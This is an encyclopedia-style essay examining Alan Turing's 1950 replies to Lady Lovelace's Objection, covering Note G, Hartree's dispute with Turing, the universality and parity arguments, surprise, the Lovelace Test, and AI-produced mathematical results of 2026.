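# Alan Turing's 1950 reply to "Lady Lovelace's Objection"

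## Ada Lovelace's remark and how it reached Turing

Lady Lovelace's Objection is an argument against the possibility of thinking machines. It holds that a computer originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing, the English mathematician who had described a universal computing machine in 1936, named the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper in the philosophical journal *Mind*. It was the sixth of nine objections he set out to answer there. Ada Lovelace had died nearly a century earlier. Her remark is two sentences long and concerns a single machine that nobody ever finished. Turing's reply is much longer and has several parts, which do not all answer the same claim.

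### The Analytical Engine and Note G

The machine was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer designed by Charles Babbage, who was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge from 1828 to 1839. It would hold numbers on columns of wheels and take its instructions from punched cards, which Babbage borrowed from Jacquard's looms. It could wind the cards back and reuse them, so a few instructions would be enough for a long calculation. By Lovelace's count, three cards could replace 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. The Engine could also switch to a different process when a specified condition arose. A large model was under construction when Babbage died in 1871, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, but nobody ever built a full-scale version.

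Babbage lectured on his design for the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, then an obscure military engineer and later prime minister of Italy, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842, and Lovelace translated it the next year. Babbage suggested that she add some notes of her own, and she wrote seven, lettered A to G. Rice (2024), in *An Enchantress of Number?*, counts 41 pages of Notes to 25 pages of translation.

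Most of Note G is a worked example. Lovelace shows how the Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears when one expands $x/(e^x-1)$ as a series. In her numbering, which uses odd subscripts, the rule is:

$$0 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n-1}{2n+1} + B_1\,\frac{2n}{2} + B_3\,\frac{2n(2n-1)(2n-2)}{2\cdot 3\cdot 4} + \dots + B_{2n-1}$$

For $n=1$ the rule reduces to $0 = -\tfrac{1}{6} + B_1$, so $B_1 = 1/6$. For $n=2$ it becomes $0 = -\tfrac{3}{10} + 2B_1 + B_3$, and substituting $B_1 = 1/6$ gives $B_3 = -1/30$. Each number goes into the calculation of the next, and the Engine could continue for as long as someone kept turning it. Lovelace told Babbage she wanted to show the Engine finding something "without having been worked out by human head & hands first".

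The famous remark comes near the start of the same Note. Lovelace first warns against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. She says people tend to overrate a new thing, then undervalue it when their first notions prove untenable. She then writes: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing ..."

Lovelace's next sentences are less well known but clarify what she meant. She writes that the Engine can follow analysis (roughly, the algebra and calculus of her day) but cannot anticipate analytical relations or truths. Its role is to help people use what they already know. She thinks it will also influence science indirectly, by prompting people to have new ideas. To put mathematics into a form the Engine can handle, people must rearrange its truths and formulae, and in doing so they will see old subjects in a new light and look into them more deeply. She calls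 this consequence somewhat speculative.

### One machine or all machines?

Lovelace denies that the Engine can find the rule, but she accepts that it can produce a result nobody had before. Her Bernoulli example would make no sense if "originate" meant producing a new result. In Note F she says that the Engine can solve a formula nobody has ever worked out, as long as we know the series of operations. She even imagines people inventing arbitrary laws for series and setting the Engine to work on them, which would yield numbers no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she ranks this as a philosophical amusement.

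A case in Menabrea's article shows the difference. He considers an expression whose value becomes π when a quantity $n$ in it is infinite. The Engine cannot carry out an infinite calculation, and it cannot anticipate the result either, because, in Lovelace's translation, it is "no thinking being". But before the machine starts, a person who has foreseen the case can prepare a card that puts π directly in the right column.

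The two sentences could be read as a caution about one machine or as a limit on all machines. Rice treats them as a summary of Lovelace's views on whether artificial intelligence is possible.

The two sentences do not support so broad a reading. They are about the Analytical Engine, they come straight after a warning against both overrating and underrating it, and Lovelace had no other computer to generalise from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music.

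Lovelace's reasoning can nevertheless be extended to other machines, because it does not depend on the Engine's wheels or cards. If the Engine originates nothing because people must supply its instructions, the same should hold for any machine that works from instructions people supply. Lovelace never stated this general limit, but twentieth-century readers drew it from her caution about the Engine. Turing would give another reason to connect the Engine with other machines, pointing out that it was universal and could, with enough storage and speed, mimic any other digital computer.

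### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computing pioneer who became a professor at Cambridge in October 1946, was the most important reader. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection* (2024), a history of Hartree's dispute with Turing, Gonçalves writes that the two men had different ideas of what a computer was. Hartree stressed its unprecedented speed and wanted to use it in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing was thinking of biology and cognition, and of machines that might outperform people intellectually.

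The dispute began over the term "electronic brain". On 4 November 1946, the newspaper article *An "Electronic Brain"*, in the *Press*, reported Admiral Mountbatten's talk of a revolution of the mind, along with the prospect of a machine that played chess. Three days later, *The Times* printed a letter from Hartree objecting to the term. He wrote that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators (quoted in Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024).

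That same day *The Daily Telegraph* ran interviews with both men about the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. Gonçalves compares their answers in *Can machines think?* (2021). Hartree said that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing foresaw a time, possibly in thirty years, when asking the machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. Hartree also thought the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Despite his protest against the phrase, the *Surrey Comet* told its readers about "Britain's new electronic brain" on 9 November, in a report based on a talk with Turing and reproduced in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*.

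Turing answered in a lecture in February 1947. He granted that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but asked whether this always had to be so, and called for a machine that could learn from experience. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's writings before November 1946 and infers that Hartree's challenge helped to turn him towards it. The timing is suggestive, but Turing may already have been developing the idea without writing about it.

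Hartree brought Lovelace into the dispute in 1949 with his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. He had come across her paper in the 1889 reprint by Babbage's son. In the book he recalls protesting in 1946 against the term "electronic brain" because it would suggest to a layman that the equipment could think for itself, whereas the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. He held that this was so even when the instructions involved "judgment". He says he found only afterwards that Lovelace had made the same point a hundred years earlier, and he quotes her two sentences. According to Gonçalves, Turing began to cite Lovelace only after the book came out.

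Hartree says that Lovelace's words do not rule out building equipment that thinks for itself, or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He calls it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether this is possible in principle. He adds that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this property.

Gonçalves and Turing differ on which time Hartree means. Gonçalves thinks Hartree is referring to the machines of the 1940s and answering Turing's lecture. Turing, who quotes the passage in 1950 and says he thoroughly agrees with it, takes it to be about the evidence available to Lovelace. If Gonçalves is right, Turing was agreeing with a milder claim than Hartree had made.

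### The sixth of nine objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In a later version, the machine's opponent is a man, and the interrogator has to pick out the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play this so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

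The game and its rules take up about three pages of Turing's paper, compared with six on digital computers and more than eighteen on the objections and learning machines, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025). The objections range from the theological (God gives souls to people and not to machines) to extra-sensory perception. Just before Lovelace's objection, Turing discusses a group he calls "Arguments from Various Disabilities", which claim that a machine will never be kind, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. His list includes "do something really new", with a page reference to his reply to Lovelace. Turing suspected that people mostly arrive at such claims by induction from the limited machines they have seen. He returns to Lovelace twice in the paper's last section, on learning machines.

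Gonçalves says that Turing answers the nine objections through the imitation game. That description fits several of his replies well, but it fits his reply to Lovelace's objection, number (6), badly, because he doesn't mention the game there. He argues instead about what machines can do and what people are entitled to claim for themselves, so someone who thinks the game is a poor test of thinking still has to deal with this reply.

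### Four claims under one name

Turing discusses four claims under Lovelace's name. One is her own, that the Engine originates nothing. Another is that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing then adds two "variants", that a machine can never do anything really new and that it can never take us by surprise.

Lovelace wrote that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order, which means that it can do everything we know how to order. The version with "only" looks like a quotation, but she didn't write it, and it makes the converse claim that everything the Engine can do is something we know how to order. Adding the word turns a claim about the Engine's ability into a limit on it. Turing knew the difference. On page 459 he quotes the version with "only", calls it strange, and in a footnote tells the reader to compare Lovelace's statement, "which does not contain the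 word 'only'". Yet five pages earlier he had reported her objection as saying that the machine "can only do what we tell it to do".

The word came from the 1940s, when it appeared in Hartree's letter to *The Times* and in the version of the complaint that Turing repeated in his 1947 lecture. It is less clear how much the footnote helps him. Lovelace's second sentence, taken alone, sets no upper limit on the Engine. But she denies in the sentence before it that the Engine originates anything, and in the one after it that the Engine can anticipate truths, so the whole passage does set a limit, though a vaguer one than the slogan.

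"Tell" and "know how to order" also differ in meaning. A person can put a programme into a machine without understanding what it will make the machine do. In a sense, that person has told the machine what to do, but it would be odd to say he knew how to order the result.

Restating the objection in terms of novelty or surprise moves it further from Note G. Turing prefers the version about surprise because it is "a more direct challenge", and it is also easier to test, since we can ask whether a machine has ever surprised anybody. Lovelace, though, did not object to the idea that the Engine could produce new results. If it had been built and had printed a Bernoulli number that no one had calculated, the number would have been new and might well have surprised whoever read it. She would still have said that the Engine had originated nothing, because people had given it the rule.

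## Turing's answers from universality and from human originality

Turing begins his reply by agreeing with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself. But a machine may have an ability that nobody has evidence for, and Turing calls it "quite possible" that the machines in question could think for themselves. He supports this with an argument from universality. He then answers the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking whether people do.

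### A big enough Analytical Engine

The argument from universality takes up two sentences on page 450. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some discrete-state machine can think for itself.
2. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable programme, it could mimic any discrete-state machine.
3. So with enough storage and speed, and a suitable programme, the Engine could mimic a machine that thinks for itself.
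4. A machine that mimics a machine that thinks for itself also, in a sense, thinks for itself.
5. So the Engine could, in a sense, have thought for itself.

Turing states the first three steps. He leaves out the fourth, but without it he could conclude only that the Engine might have produced a good imitation.

A digital computer mimics a discrete-state machine, one that moves in separate steps between a finite number of definite states, by looking up the machine's behaviour in stored tables. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round through 120° every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. One table gives the next position for each present position and lever setting, and another shows when the lamp is on. With both tables in its store, the computer reads the lever, looks up the next position, reports whether the lamp is on, and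 repeats. The same method works for any machine with a finite table.

Machines with more states need more storage. Turing measures storage capacity by the logarithm to base two of the number of states, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ for the three-state wheel and about 165,000 for the computer then working at Manchester. He thought a machine might need a capacity of up to $10^9$ to play the imitation game well, some 6,000 times the Manchester figure, and he put the Engine's speed at about a hundredth of the Manchester machine's. The Engine that Babbage planned therefore could not have mimicked a thinking machine in practice, but Turing's claim is about the kind of machine it was.

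### The premise the objector denies

The conclusion is conditional, since Turing writes "suppose that some discrete-state machine has the property". Someone who thinks machines can't originate anything will refuse to grant this, and can reverse the argument. If no Engine could think for itself, however large and fast, and a large and fast Engine could mimic every discrete-state machine, then no discrete-state machine thinks for itself. Both versions are valid if we grant the fourth step.

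The argument does establish that whether machines can think has the same answer for the Engine as for later digital computers. Nobody can hold that the Engine was incapable of thought because it was made of wheels, but that an electronic computer might think. Turing calls the importance people attach to electricity a superstition. This raises some difficulty for Hartree, who had allowed that future equipment might have a property that existing machines seemed to lack. If the future equipment is digital, it differs from existing machines only in storage, speed and programming.

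The first premise is easier to grant for some properties than for others. Hartree had mentioned two, thinking for itself and acquiring a conditioned reflex, and a machine with two states can acquire a conditioned reflex. In its first state it responds to food and ignores a bell. When food and bell come together, it moves to its second state, where it responds to the bell alone. The Engine could certainly have mimicked that, but hardly anyone would call it thinking. The premise that some machine can think for itself is what is in dispute.

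Turing can't use the human brain here as an example of a machine that thinks for itself, because on the next page he says that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". His reason is that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He argues that a discrete-state machine could still imitate a continuous one well enough to fool an interrogator. Graham Oppy and David Dowe doubt that he gives enough reason to believe this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

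Computationalism, the view that all thought is computation, would supply the premise Turing's argument lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a short argument that digital computers can think because thought is some kind of computation and universal computers can perform every possible computation. This supports Turing's conclusion better than his own argument does, because it doesn't assume that a thinking machine exists. But an objector who denies that machines can originate anything has little reason to accept computationalism.

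Lovelace could instead have accepted the first three steps and still replied that the Engine originated nothing, since its programmer had copied the table from a machine that did originate something. Her own statement that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform comes close to asserting universality. Turing also says that people must programme the computer afresh for each machine they want it to mimic, so somebody has to supply the table.

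### Is mimicking a machine that originates itself originating?

If a machine composed a new tune, we could mimic it by recording the tune and playing it back, but the recorder would have originated nothing. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, raised a general version of this worry in 1956. They pointed out that a machine with a stored response to every possible input could pass Turing's test without doing what we ordinarily call thinking. Jack Copeland replies, in his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), that no real machine could store and search such a table in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world. This may answer the objection to the test, but it doesn't defend the fourth step if mimicking means only giving the same outputs.

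A universal computer that works from the composing machine's table gives the same outputs and also goes through a coded counterpart of each of that machine's states, in the same order. If the composing machine tries a hundred phrases and rejects ninety, so does the computer. If the computer runs first, it produces the tune first. That seems enough for originating the tune if "originate" means producing something new, but it isn't enough if the word means being the true source, because the table still came from elsewhere.

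The philosopher John Searle would object to the fourth step however the mimicry worked. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for handling Chinese symbols, and gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle thinks the same holds for any computer simulation of a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the reply that the person is only part of the system, and that we should ask whether the whole system understands.

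Searle's objection is stronger against the claim that computers can understand than against the claim that they can originate something. Simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet, but simulating addition gives the right sum, and simulating a search for a proof can produce a proof, whether or not the computer understands it.

### "Nothing new under the sun"

In his second argument, Turing replies to the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new". He says one may parry this "for a moment" with the old saying that there is nothing new under the sun. He then asks who can be sure that his own original work did not just grow from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying well-known principles.

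This is a parity argument: a supposed defect of machines is equally found in humans, so it can't separate the two. Turing makes it cautiously, asking how people could be sure they ever do anything original rather than claiming that they never do. The words "for a moment" suggest that he didn't expect the reply to hold for long, and he moves at once to the claim about surprise. The one-line proverb fits the view of his friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as propaganda. Gandy remembered him reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

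Turing had made a more careful argument in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects that of its creator, and compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but wouldn't claim the results unless he had communicated them to the pupil. The teacher might foresee roughly what the pupil would do, but not the detail. Turing thought this situation already arose to a small degree with "paper machines" for chess, which are sets of written rules that a person carries out by hand. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he returned to the question of where the originality lies.

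Turing uses teaching in opposite ways in the two texts. In 1948, a pupil keeps the credit despite having had a teacher, so a machine might keep it despite having had a programmer. In 1950, teaching casts doubt on the pupil's originality. The two arguments are consistent, and they are stronger together. If instruction rules out originality, then educated people don't have it. If it doesn't, then the mere fact that someone programmed a machine can't show that the machine lacks originality.

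The comparison's weak point is the condition that the teacher hasn't communicated the result. A teacher who gives a pupil a formula and tells him to put in $n=5$ has not told him the answer, but we wouldn't call the answer the pupil's discovery. Lovelace's Engine was in roughly the same position with the Bernoulli numbers. The comparison works much better when what the pupil found is far from what the teacher supplied. It also assumes that the pupil brings something of his own to the lesson, and an objector will say that a computer brings nothing.

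### Determinism, biology and the limits of parity

Oppy and Dowe develop the parity argument in two ways. First, they suppose that the world is deterministic, so the laws of nature and the starting conditions of the universe fix everything people do. In one sense, nothing "really new" ever happens in such a world, although events could still surprise us. If something is really new only when it isn't determined in advance, people may be no more able than machines to produce it.

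The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply to readers who take Lovelace's objection to be about free will. On this view, physical organisms are deterministic systems too, so if we are free, freedom must be compatible with determinism, and computers might also have it. Randomness among subatomic particles wouldn't distinguish us from machines, because they are made of the same particles.

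These replies succeed against anyone who thinks something can be new only if the laws of physics don't determine it. Few people who deny that machines do anything new seem to hold this view. They would call Newton's calculus new without first asking whether the universe is deterministic.

Oppy and Dowe's other comparison is closer to the objection. They say that a computer can do only what its programme permits, but that a person can likewise do only what human biology and genetic inheritance permit. They find it hard to say whether the constraints on a fast computer with a sufficiently complex programme would differ in kind from ours. This is a good answer to the complaint that programmes limit machines, but a weaker one to the complaint that programmes have authors. Nobody wrote the human genome to get a particular theorem out of Newton, whereas Lovelace wrote out the steps for the Bernoulli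 numbers in order to compute them. The teacher in Turing's reply is a better comparison than genes for that complaint, because a teacher has aims.

Even if people can't be sure that their own work is original, it doesn't follow that a computer's work is. This rejoinder to Turing is correct, but it is compatible with his argument, which is about whether machines can think. Everyone agrees that people think. If people turn out not to originate anything in the strict sense used in Lady Lovelace's Objection, then thinking doesn't require originating in that sense, and a machine's failure to do so is no evidence that it can't think.

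A more serious difficulty is that the seeds planted by teaching had to come from somewhere. Any one mathematician may owe everything to teachers, but mathematicians as a group had no teacher, and they still developed calculus. An objector can therefore give up the claim that each thinker is original and say that humanity originated mathematics, while machines have only received it. In 1950 the objector could have added that no machine had contributed much to it.

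### New theorems in 2026

That addition is no longer available. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42 per cent came with a complete proof that a computer can check. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

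A count of solved problems can overstate novelty. On the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had been solved years before, and that their change of status only recorded a rediscovery. Nobody had an old proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though. If "really new" means that no one had the result before, machines have done really new things.

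An objector might grant that the machines produced new results but deny that they had new ideas, saying that they only searched faster than people can. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim), as Leech and colleagues report, and most were general proofs. This counts against the version of the objection which says that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

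The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction is more useful here because Sauer could see where some of the ideas came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative".

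This is very nearly what Turing described as the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Sauer had the trick for years without having the solutions, so it would be odd to conclude that they weren't new. Sauer also mentions the common wisdom that each mathematician has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. Reusing a trick in an unexpected place should count as originality in the model's work if it does in Sauer's papers.

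Who deserves credit is a separate question, as the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows. OpenAI submitted a computer-checked proof that the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Since a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, the five experts who examined it were more concerned with whether its definitions matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first theorem was a bit too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also write that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

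The committee could have made the same complaint about a human author with a poor bibliography. The theorem was new with or without proper citations, but it still should have had them. Turing's 1948 rule divides the credit sensibly here, since the earlier researchers can claim the groundwork they communicated but not the theorem. The rule doesn't cover how to divide the rest between the model and the people who built it. Outsiders often lack the facts to try, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, and in Alpöge's case a mathematician and the models worked together.

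The 2026 results also bear on the argument from universality. If the property in its first premise is the ability to find mathematical truths that nobody knew, some discrete-state machines now have it, because these models run on digital computers. An Analytical Engine with enough storage and speed could run the same programmes and print the same proofs. Lovelace wrote that the Engine could not anticipate analytical truths, and she was right about the Engine that Babbage designed. But if the property is being the true source of a proof, rather than the place where it first appeared, the premise is as disputable as it was in 1950.

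## Turing's answer that machines surprise him

Turing next considers the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". A single surprise is enough to refute it, and Turing replies from his own experience that machines surprise him "with great frequency".

Turing says machines surprise him because he doesn't do enough calculation to decide what to expect, or does it in a hurry and takes risks. For example, he might suppose that the voltage at one point ought to be the same as at another, and assume that it is. He is often wrong, and by the time he has done the experiment he has forgotten the assumption, so the result surprises him. He grants that this lays him open to lectures on his "vicious ways", but says it gives no reason to doubt that he is surprised.

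Turing's example of an unexpected voltage is a fair answer to the claim that machines never surprise people, since the cause of the surprise doesn't matter to that claim. But it is an odd example to use against Lovelace. She was writing about what the Engine could do with its instructions, and an unexpected voltage need not have anything to do with a programme. Bad wiring in an old house can also surprise an electrician, but nobody thinks the house has originated anything.

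### Whose creative act?

Turing doesn't expect to silence his critic, who will probably say that the surprise comes from "some creative mental act" of Turing's own and does the machine no credit. This is plausible in the voltage example, where the circuit behaved normally and the surprise came from Turing's mistaken expectation.

Turing replies that the critic has gone back to the argument from consciousness, the fourth of the nine objections, which Turing considers closed. He had taken that argument from Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing answered that the most extreme version of this view implies that you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that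 other people think, so we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

The critic need not accept that the two arguments are the same. We can ask whether Turing or the machine deserves the credit without any theory of consciousness, because the question is about who contributed what. Two people who agree that no computer is conscious could still disagree about whether a chess programme or its author found a winning move.

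Turing adds a better reply, which is that appreciating a surprise takes just as much of a creative mental act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". A reader whom Newton surprises must also have expectations and notice that they have failed, but we still give Newton credit. This is another parity argument, since it holds that the observer's contribution can't disqualify a machine if it doesn't disqualify a man.

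This removes the critic's reason for denying the machine credit but doesn't supply a reason for giving it any. The book on Turing's list is a counterexample to any stronger conclusion, because it can astonish a reader with ideas that its author originated. A defender of Lovelace would say that a computer is in the same position as the book, with the programmer as author. Surprise alone therefore can't prove that a machine originated something, and Turing doesn't say in this passage that it can. He claims only to meet one variant of the objection, and he succeeds.

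### Seeing all the consequences at once

Turing then attributes the belief that machines can't surprise people to a fallacy "to which philosophers and mathematicians are particularly subject". The fallacy is to assume that when a mind takes in a fact, all the consequences of that fact come to mind at the same time. Philosophers now call this logical omniscience. Turing thinks the assumption is very useful in many circumstances, but false. People who forget that it is false then assume that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

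Eight pages later, in a discussion of random search, Turing uses a puzzle that illustrates the mistake well: which number between 50 and 200 equals the square of the sum of its digits? Anyone who understands the question has all the information needed to answer it, but few readers will see the answer without doing some work, and Turing doesn't give it.

One way to find it is to test 51, then 52, and so on. The thirty-first number is 81, whose digits add up to 9. A quicker way is to notice that the answer must be a perfect square, which leaves only 64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196 to test.

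An even neater method uses the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. If the digits add up to $s$ and the number is $s^2$, then 9 must divide $s^2 - s$, which is $s(s-1)$. Since $s$ and $s-1$ have no common factor, 9 must divide one of them. The number lies between 50 and 200, so $s$ lies between 8 and 14 and must be 9 or 10. The digits of 100 add up to 1, not 10, so the number is 81.

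All three methods use only the question and some arithmetic, but a person could be quite pleased to have found the last one. A programmer who tells a machine to test 51, 52 and so on knows exactly how to order the search but does not know that the machine will print 81.

Lovelace's Bernoulli programme shows that she didn't commit this fallacy. Turing's diagnosis fits someone who thinks that because a machine follows instructions, its output can't tell the person who wrote them anything new.

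But the diagnosis does raise a difficulty for Lovelace's claim. Theorems are consequences of axioms, so if working out consequences never counted as originating something, no mathematician would have originated a theorem. Anyone defending her claim has to say when it does count. Lovelace supplied the steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, but nobody can supply the steps of a proof that hasn't been found yet. That difference seems important, and it would remain even if the proof surprised no one.

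### The Manchester programme

Turing used a more striking example of unpredictability against the eighth objection, which says that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He had set up a programme on the Manchester computer that used only 1000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. He argued that failing to find laws behind a person's behaviour doesn't show that there are none.

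The arithmetic supports Turing. There are about $10^{16}$ possible inputs. He suggests a thousand years as a reasonable time for studying a machine, and at two seconds a question, an observer could test fewer than two inputs in every million in that time. The observer would have to guess the rule because listing all the replies would be impossible.

Turing could have worked out any of the machine's sixteen-digit replies by hand, given the programme and enough patience. The people who couldn't predict the replies hadn't seen the machine's instructions, whereas in the voltage example the expert himself was wrong. Neither case looks like origination, and a number that nobody could predict may still be of no interest to anyone.

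### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) take a much harsher view of Turing's reply in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They call it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to Oppy and Dowe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bringsjord and his colleagues accept that computers do things we don't intend, because we aren't clever or careful enough or because the hardware occasionally fails. But they think we wouldn't want to say that the computer had originated something in any of these cases. They are right that Lovelace's own claim survives, but "incompetent" is unfair, since Turing refutes the claim he set out to refute.

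They also object that the imitation game encourages trickery. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) reports Bringsjord's view that a machine which sounds human enough to fool people may show only the cunning of its creators. The three authors proposed the Lovelace Test instead. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets it out, an artificial agent $a$ with a human designer $h$ passes if and only if:

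1. $a$ produces an output $o$.
2. $a$ produces $o$ by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. $h$, or someone with the same knowledge and resources as $h$, cannot explain how $a$ produced $o$.

The third condition is harder to meet than surprise, because people can often explain a result they failed to predict. The results from Turing's circuit, the search that stopped at 81 and the Manchester programme would all fail it. Turing could find out why the voltages differed, the programmer can explain why the search stopped, and Turing could trace any reply from the programme.

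Bringsjord told Vice that engineers might get "a small bit of surprise" from a system, but they basically know exactly what to expect. Turing's testimony is good evidence against this. He had designed a computer and written programmes himself, and he said he often didn't know what to expect.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build one could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, even a learning system would fail, because its designer could deduce what data it had needed.

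Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. With a complete record of a neural network's run, an engineer could in principle account for every multiplication that led to a proof and still not know why the network tried one lemma rather than another. If accounting for the multiplications is enough, no computer can pass the test, and perhaps no person could either if a neuroscientist had a similar record of the brain. If it isn't enough, a tangled programme that prints gibberish might pass, because none of the conditions requires good output.

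The test can also give different results for identical machines, which is awkward. Suppose one engineer designs a machine and understands it thoroughly, while another arrives at an identical machine by trial and error without ever understanding how it works. Both machines print the same poem, but only the second passes. Bringsjord and colleagues might accept this, since they wanted a test of the relation between a system, its output and its architect. But Lovelace was concerned with where the result came from, and an architect's ignorance doesn't establish that.

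In Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and sets constraints in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is of the chosen type and meets the constraints, whether or not anyone can explain how the agent produced it. A referee vetoes requests that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the result need not be better than an unskilled person could produce.

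To compare agents, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in each round until the agent fails. The score is the average round of first failure. An agent that fails three evaluators in rounds 4, 6 and 8 scores 6. (Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but that would be 5.)

In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass his Lovelace 2.0 test, in which a machine must create something, such as a story, that meets an evaluator's requirements. Language models now write such stories on request, but Lovelace had already said that the Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. An evaluator may know what to ask for without knowing how to write it, so a pass shows that the machine can do more than carry out steps its user could have listed. It doesn't establish whether the story's true source is the machine, its makers or the writers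 it learned from.

### New sentences, rainbows and move 37

Oppy and Dowe defend Turing against Bringsjord and colleagues by lowering the standard for originating something. They say that people originate something, in the relevant sense, nearly every time they have a conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If so, the imitation game is a good test of origination. Oppy and Dowe leave open whether computers can produce such sentences, but language models now do so routinely.

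This defends the imitation game better than it defends the appeal to surprise. Perhaps nobody has ever said "The bakery shuts at two because Maria is seeing her dentist", but the sentence would hardly surprise a customer. Bringsjord could also reply that Lovelace meant more than composing such a sentence, but he would then have to say what more a speaker must do.

Delacroix (2021) argues in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. A rainbow may surprise us, for example, while a friend's original theorem may not. Delacroix distinguishes trivial surprises, which come from our limited ability to store and process data, from those that lead us to question our understanding of ourselves or our surroundings. The second kind is closer to what the literary scholar Philip Fisher calls wonder, though Fisher's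 wonder requires a complete absence of expectation. Turing's hurried calculations produce only trivial surprises. Delacroix had earlier called Turing's reply "a bit quick" in *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018), partly because it relies on this ambiguity.

Delacroix also considers whether an attempt to be original helped to produce the surprise, as it does with many works of art but not with a rainbow. Delacroix thinks that only deep surprises produced partly by such an attempt bear on Lovelace's claim, and that today's computers lack the interpretive abilities to try to be original.

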